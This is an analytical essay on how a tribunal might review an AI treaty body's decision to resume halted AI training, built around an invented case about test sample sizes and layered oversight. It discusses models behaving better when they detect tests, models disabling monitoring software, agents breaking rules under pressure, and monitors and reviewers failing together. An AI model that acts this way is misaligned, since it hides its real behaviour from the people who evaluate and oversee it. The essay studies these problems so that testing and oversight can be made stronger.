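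Another weakness of AI tests, which food tests do not share, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The bacteria that cause fire blight, by contrast, behave the same whether or not a scientist is watching. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could.

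Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks it does not detect as tests, and never when it detects a test. If it detects nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. They can correct the result only if they know how often the model detects tests, and running more tests of the same kind will not reveal that. A reviewing body could fairly ask whether the technical body had considered this problem, without trying to work out the true rate itself.

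The evidence also ages quickly. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an update on the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming harder as the models improve.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about six over the 20 months of the Japan–Apples dispute, so a limit that was safe when the case began might be too high by the end. A halt that also restricted research would slow this decline, but a more basic problem would remain because a resumption decision concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Europe lost the hormones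 dispute because its studies did not cover the residues in question, and a technical body would similarly need to explain why results from existing models apply to larger ones.

### How far the experts agree

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research on the most advanced AI. Many of them work or have worked for developers, so independent advisers would be hard to find. In the debate about perplexity, for example, Pachocki and Kaplan are senior scientists at companies that the limit would bind, and Larsen and Lifland belong to a group that campaigns for a slowdown. Under the Appellate Body's ruling on expert bias, a party could object to any of the four as a tribunal's independent adviser, but each side could still call them as its own witnesses.

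Even well-qualified people can disagree about which safety research is worth doing, though they may agree more about whether a finished safeguard passed a particular test. Disagreement would therefore be a bigger problem for MIRI's first condition, the quality of the research field, than for a numerical threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two experts compare pairs of research proposals. Each picks the better proposal in 80 per cent of the pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68 per cent of the pairs. A tribunal with one adviser could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different one.

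Scientific disagreement would also have a different effect than at the WTO, where a government may rely on a respectable minority of scientists, a rule the judges connected with life-threatening risks. If a reviewing body copied that rule without its purpose, the technical body could restart training because a few respected experts thought it safe. If resumption required consensus, a respectable minority could block it. Drafters would have to choose between these rules or specify how much dissent would block resumption.

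### Whether a tribunal should review the decision at all

One objection to review is that it seems odd to give judges the last word if governments created a technical body because judges cannot assess AI safety. Judges might mistake a clear report for a sound one, and the technical body might learn to write for lawyers. More people would also see secret material. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let a tribunal overrule them both, especially since the United States has already disabled the WTO's Appellate Body over complaints that it exceeded its powers.

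Another objection is that tribunals are too slow. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. None of the tribunals described so far has decided a scientific dispute nearly that quickly.

The best argument for review is that a mistake would affect countries with no vote. Under MIRI's draft, the council could invite other states to its discussions, but those states could not block a decision to resume. A government that feared for its population and had no legal way to object might turn to sanctions or sabotage. MIRI wants a dispute process to prevent unnecessary action of that kind, and the same reasoning applies to disputes about science. Review would also give the technical body a reason to record its evidence before deciding, and doing so could reveal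 gaps.

The objection about competence is weaker if the tribunal examines only whether the reasons support the decision and returns a faulty decision to the technical body. That leaves the scientific judgment with the experts. The objection about speed applies fully to emergency restrictions, which should take effect before any review. It has less force against a decision to resume, because the halt could continue during the case. But then any state could delay training by filing a weak complaint, even if it only wanted time for its companies to catch up. A short deadline for the ruling would limit that abuse, as would an early hearing to dismiss complaints that identify no specific fault in the decision.

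## A worked review of a contested decision to resume AI training

The following case is invented. A treaty has halted large AI training runs, and a technical body of 11 experts may allow one to go ahead if two conditions hold. Serious misbehavior by AI models, such as disabling the software that monitors them, must occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The body must also judge human oversight adequate. No court has reviewed a decision like this, so the rulings in the case are inferences from the disputes over food safety and whaling.

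A developer wants to train a larger successor to its current model. Testers give the current model 3,000 tasks, and it never seriously misbehaves. The technical body votes 7 to 4 to allow the training, with the majority reasoning that a model with no failures must be below the limit. The majority also considers oversight adequate because an automatic monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100 and human reviewers also miss 1 in 100, so together they would miss only 1 in 10,000.

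Two of the four dissenters think 3,000 runs are too few. A third thinks the monitor and the reviewers would tend to miss the same things. The fourth accepts the evidence but considers even 1 in 10,000 too dangerous. A member state with no AI industry then challenges the decision. It repeats the objections about the runs and the oversight, and adds that nobody could have tested the successor because it does not exist yet.

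### Who explains the decision, and who sees the evidence

The treaty does not assign the burden of proof, so the reviewing body follows the ICJ's approach in the whaling case and asks the technical body to explain its decision. This makes little difference to the objection about the number of runs, because the evidence for it would probably establish a prima facie case at the WTO too: the number is public, and two of the technical body's own members think it too small. The burden matters more for weaknesses that only the test records would reveal.

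The challenger therefore needs to know what the testers did. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes facts that developers should publish with any clean test result, including the number of trials, what counts as one trial, the number of failures and how strongly the results of similar trials are correlated. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

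A failure rate can depend on what counts as a trial. Testers of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, used 328 prompts and found a response that counted as harmful for four of them. They generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that a reader can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though responses are what users receive.

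The reviewing body should also ask the developer about earlier tests. A model that misbehaves on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. A developer that tested 14 versions in the same way, all with that failure rate, would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to submit.

None of these facts would help a rival build the model, so the technical body could publish them. The test tasks are more sensitive, because a developer could train a later model to pass them. The reviewing body therefore lets two experts chosen by the challenger read the tasks and the model's responses on site. The experts may report faults to the reviewing body but may not copy the material.

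### Which experts the reviewing body hears

Each side calls its own experts, and the reviewing body appoints a statistician as its independent adviser, one who has worked for neither the developer nor the technical body. Members of the technical body can testify about their reasoning, but none of them could serve as the adviser, however they voted, because they would be judging their own work or their colleagues'.

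The reviewing body asks the statistician whether 3,000 clean runs support a rate below 1 in 10,000. It does not ask whether the statistician would have allowed the training, because that decision belongs to the technical body.

On site, the challenger's experts find that the testers wrote only 300 different tasks and used ten variations of each. The complaint did not mention this because the challenger did not know it. The reviewing body lets the challenger add the point and gives the technical body a week to answer. Otherwise, the reviewing body would be relying on an argument neither side had made.

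### What 3,000 clean runs show

If a model fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the treaty's limit. Kaur calculates that testers would need 29,956 clean runs to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

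The table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass each test.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 3,000 runs | Chance of no failure in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 86% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

A model with twice the permitted failure rate would therefore pass the 3,000-run test more than half the time. Passing gives only 26 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below the limit.

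The majority could rightly answer that the treaty does not require 95 per cent confidence, which is only a convention, but it did not choose or defend another level. Kaur shows how a regulator could derive the required evidence from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate half as high are equally likely. It would then need 92,097 clean runs before treating the model as having the lower rate.

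Requiring a test with no failures can also reject models that are safe enough. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the treaty's limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. The treaty could instead allow one failure in a longer test of about 47,400 runs. One failure in that many runs gives the same upper bound of 1 in 10,000, and the model's chance of passing rises to 31 per cent.

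### Whether the tests match the risk

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula but warns that the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. The challenger's discovery casts doubt on whether the 3,000 runs were independent. A model that handles one version of a task safely will probably handle the other nine safely too, so the extra versions add less information than new tasks would.

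A standard correction, which Kaur describes as a first approximation, divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each task and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 530.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) made this kind of allowance. Its tests pressure AI agents to break rules to reach a target. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had no serious violations in 80 runs, which consisted of two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Counting only the scenarios gave an upper bound of 8.81 per cent on the rate of serious violations, whereas counting all 80 runs would have given about 4.5 per cent.

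Test tasks can also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Unless there is some reason to think the tests resemble real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures outside the test. The comparison covered only ordinary queries, so the test prompts may still resemble deliberate attacks.

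The choice of testers also matters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

In the invented case, the technical body replies that the tasks came from the developer's records of how customers use the current model. That is a sensible source, but those records would not cover work that only a more capable successor could do.

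### Evidence about a model nobody has trained

The challenger's last objection would remain even if the current model had passed a perfect test. The WTO Appellate Body considered a related problem in its 2008 ruling on hormones. It would be unethical to feed people a substance that might be toxic, so an assessor may extrapolate from animal experiments. The technical body could likewise rely on tests of the current model if it explained why the results would carry over.

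The majority wrote only that the developer would use the same safety training again. Experience with recent models suggests that this is not enough. The benchmark that put agents under pressure also compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The rate of serious violations fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate for OpenAI's GPT rose from 6.3 per cent in version 5.1 to 21.2 per cent in version 5.5, and the rate for xAI's Grok rose from 40 to 62.8 per cent.

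*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found improvements and setbacks across eight model releases. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer models in two other families.

The technical body could allow for this with a safety margin. GPT's rate rose by a factor of about 3.4. If the successor might be worse than the current model by the same factor, the current model's rate would have to be below 1 in 34,000. Showing that would take about 100,000 runs without a failure. This is only a rough guide, because a factor measured on fairly common failures may not apply to rare ones.

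A record of successful predictions would be better evidence. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a forecaster that has learned from weaker models can predict how a stronger one will behave after training on new data. A developer could make similar predictions about the successor, and the technical body could approve the training in stages, checking the predictions at each stage. Finke likewise envisages a treaty that raises the amount of computation it allows in gradual steps. Staged approval would limit the damage from a wrong prediction, though it would not help if the model became dangerous between two checks.

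### The oversight judgment and the four dissents

The majority's oversight calculation is correct only if the monitor and the reviewers fail independently. When nobody knows whether two safeguards are independent, *R-BED* puts the chance that both fail between zero and the lower of the two failure rates, which here is 1 in 100. If the reviewers mostly examine what the monitor flags, they will miss nearly everything the monitor misses. The chance that both fail could then be close to 1 in 100, a hundred times what the majority assumed.

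The third dissenter was right to object, and a court can see why without expertise in AI oversight. Testers could settle the point by planting the same dangerous actions for both safeguards to catch and counting how many both missed. A court would find it much harder to check a broader judgment, such as whether the human reviewers would resist pressure from their managers.

The vote itself should carry little weight. In the hormones dispute, the WTO Appellate Body thought it "too rigid" to automatically give more weight to the majority view among the experts. A calculation supports this. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, each member is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority in a 7–4 vote then has a 23 per cent chance of being wrong. The real chance would probably be higher, because all 11 members read the same test report and could have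 made the same mistake.

The dissents are more useful as a list of points the majority had to answer. The majority did not answer the objections about the runs or the oversight. It did not need to answer the fourth dissenter, who disagreed with the limit itself, because the parties had already chosen that limit in the treaty. Finke expects similar disagreements between governments and an expert council, since governments may be more or less cautious than the experts or worry about different risks.

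### The result under three standards

If the reviewing body can examine only the procedure, the decision stands, because the technical body held a proper vote, published its reasons and recorded the dissents.

If the reviewing body asks whether coherent reasoning and evidence reasonably support the decision, the decision fails, because the runs do not support the numerical limit, the oversight calculation assumes independence without evidence, and the majority barely addressed the successor. The reviewing body sends the decision back without finding that the training would be unsafe, and the halt continues until the technical body decides again.

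More testing doesn't have to take long. If each run takes eight hours and the testers can do 1,000 runs at once, 30,000 runs take ten days. Writing enough different tasks and checking the model's behaviour would probably take longer than the runs.

Under de novo review, the judges would refuse permission on this evidence. But they could accept new evidence, such as another 27,000 clean runs completed during the case, and approve the training themselves. They would then be replacing the technical body's view of adequate oversight with their own.

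### Three changes to the facts

Suppose first that the current model had completed 30,000 clean runs, with the same four dissents. If the runs were independent, the upper bound would be 1 in 10,014, just inside the limit. If they again came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the bound would be about 1 in 5,300, and the two members who wanted more runs would still have a good argument. Even with independent runs, the decision would fail the test of reasonable support until the majority corrected its oversight calculation and dealt with the successor model. Once it had done both, the decision should stand despite the dissents.

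Now suppose the technical body had refused permission after 3,000 clean runs, and a state that wanted to train had challenged the refusal. The refusal would stand, because the evidence did not show that the model met the limit. A refusal after 30,000 independent clean runs would need more explanation. If the technical body wrote only that oversight was inadequate, the reviewing body should send the decision back so that the developer could learn what to fix. De novo review would be riskier here, because judges could allow the training on their own authority.

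In the last variation, the treaty lets the technical body choose the numerical limit, and the body chooses 1 in 1,000 after seeing the 3,000 clean runs. The runs satisfy the limit almost exactly, much as Japan's separate calculations all gave about 850 whales. The test could never have failed, because the body could have chosen a looser limit if the results had been worse. With three failures, for example, the upper bound would have been about 1 in 390, and the body could have chosen 1 in 300.

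A limit of 1 in 1,000 might still be reasonable, but the technical body would need a reason for it independent of the results. Kaur recommends registering the criteria before anyone decides on release. Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for relaxing a halt, subject to the parties' agreement. The organisation could learn a great deal in that time, but it would also see how existing models had performed, so it would be safer to fix the conditions before testing the model in question.

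| Facts | Procedure only | Coherent and reasonable support | De novo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after 3,000 clean runs | Stands | Goes back | Judges refuse permission |
| Approval after 30,000 independent clean runs, other reasoning unchanged | Stands | Goes back | Could go either way |
| The same, with the other reasoning repaired | Stands | Stands | Could go either way |
| Refusal after 3,000 clean runs | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |
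| Unexplained refusal after 30,000 independent clean runs | Stands unless the treaty requires reasons | Goes back | Judges could allow training |
| Limit chosen after the results | Stands unless the treaty forbids this | Goes back | Judges choose a limit |

### Writing down the standard of review

Treaty drafters could prevent much of the argument over the standard of review by writing it into the treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already does this for the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed. Under Article 189, the judges who hear cases against the Authority may not review how it uses its discretion, and may "in no case" substitute their own. A United Nations document from the negotiations explained that doing so would in effect transfer the Authority's powers to the court.

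Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) tested this article in June 2026 by suing the Authority over an inquiry into whether NORI had broken its obligations. NORI complained that nobody had properly explained the case against it. The Authority replied that its inquiries were discretionary. In *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber provisionally disagreed, because the Authority has no discretion to ignore due process. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to clarify its procedures and questions.

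A written limit on review like this would make powerful states more willing to accept review. But if drafters copied Article 189 into an AI treaty, it might shield too much. Judges could probably enforce the limit of 1 in 10,000, because it leaves the technical body no discretion. But judging whether oversight is adequate involves discretion, so the mistaken multiplication might escape review. Drafters who want judges to catch such mistakes should expressly let them ask whether the evidence and reasoning support each finding.

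### Reasons, experts and secret evidence

A duty to give reasons would let judges set aside an unexplained decision even under a narrow standard of review. In 2009, an arbitral tribunal in The Hague reviewed the boundary that a group of experts had drawn around Abyei, a disputed region of Sudan. The tribunal could intervene only if the experts had exceeded their mandate. It found that they had, by not giving sufficient reasons for the eastern and western boundaries, according to Sudan Tribune's *Abyei Arbitration court redefines bonders of the disputed area* (2009).

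No source proposes a duty to answer dissents, but the invented case suggests that one would be useful, since the dissents describe two of the three main faults. A member who wanted to block every approval could file dozens of objections, so the treaty could require answers only to scientific objections that might change the result.

A standing list of experts would save time. One WTO panel needed about four months to find its advisers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses lists of approved inspectors for visits to suspected sites, and both the state under inspection and the state that requested the visit must accept the team. A treaty could choose a reviewing body's advisers in the same way. The list would need frequent updating, because AI experts often move between companies, universities and governments, and these moves might create conflicts of interest.

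Scher and colleagues provide for closed technical sessions to handle secret evidence, and tell inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Neither provision guarantees that a challenger can see the evidence. Giving the challenger's chosen experts on-site access, as in the invented case, would let them examine it. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the experts could not discuss everything they saw with the government that chose them. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because without such access nobody outside the technical body would have discovered that the 3,000 runs came from only 300 tasks.

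### Deadlines, and whether training waits

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer does not settle the matter, the Executive Council rules on it, with no deadline. The council also oversees the technical body, so a complaint about that body would need a more independent judge.

International tribunals can work much faster than the ICJ did in the whaling case, where the two sides had until March 2012, more than 21 months after Australia sued, to file one written argument each. The seabed judges issued their provisional order 43 days after NORI sued. The Abyei tribunal had 90 days from the end of its hearings to issue its award and met the deadline, according to the American Society of International Law's *Abyei Arbitration*.

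A two-month limit on a full ruling on a resumption decision would be demanding but probably workable if the technical body had its record ready. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by about a sixth in that time. A small country might struggle to prepare a case so quickly, which is another reason to publish the basic facts about the tests with the decision.

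Training should normally wait for the ruling, since a court cannot undo training that has already happened. The law of the sea convention has a similar rule. Under *Section 4. The Authority*, if one-fourth of the Seabed Authority's members ask a court whether a proposal conforms to the convention, the Authority's assembly must postpone its vote until it receives the answer. An AI treaty could make training wait automatically if one-fourth of the member states supported a complaint, and otherwise let the reviewing body decide whether it should wait. This would stop a single state from using a weak case to delay a rival, but a small country with a good case and few allies might have to depend on the judges to act quickly.

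Any interim order needs precise wording. In the ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber case, the president told both sides to avoid anything that might hinder the Chamber's later orders. NORI's contract was due to expire within weeks, but the Authority responded by suspending work on NORI's application to extend it. The Authority granted the extension two days after the Chamber's ruling, with two days left on the contract.

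### Sending the decision back or replacing it

The Abyei tribunal could replace the experts' decision, which gave the parties a final answer. According to the award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the parties' agreement required the arbitrators to draw the boundary themselves if the experts had exceeded their mandate. Mondaq's *The Abyei Arbitration and the Rule of Law* (2017), the abstract of a law review article, criticises the arbitrators for professing restraint while disregarding the experts' thoroughly reasoned determination.

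In Abyei, the tribunal had a practical reason to replace the experts' boundary, because the region needed one and rejecting the experts' version left a gap. If a reviewing body rejects a decision to resume AI training, the halt stays in place, so the reviewing body has less need to supply its own answer and can leave the scientific judgment to the technical body.

The main argument for replacement is that a technical body could keep making the same decision with slightly different reasons. Japan raised a similar problem when it lost the whaling case and started a new programme the next year. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the technical body to correct each fault before it voted again, and by sending the second decision to the same judges for a quick check. If the technical body had refused permission, it should also have a deadline for deciding again, or it could continue the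 halt indefinitely by doing nothing.
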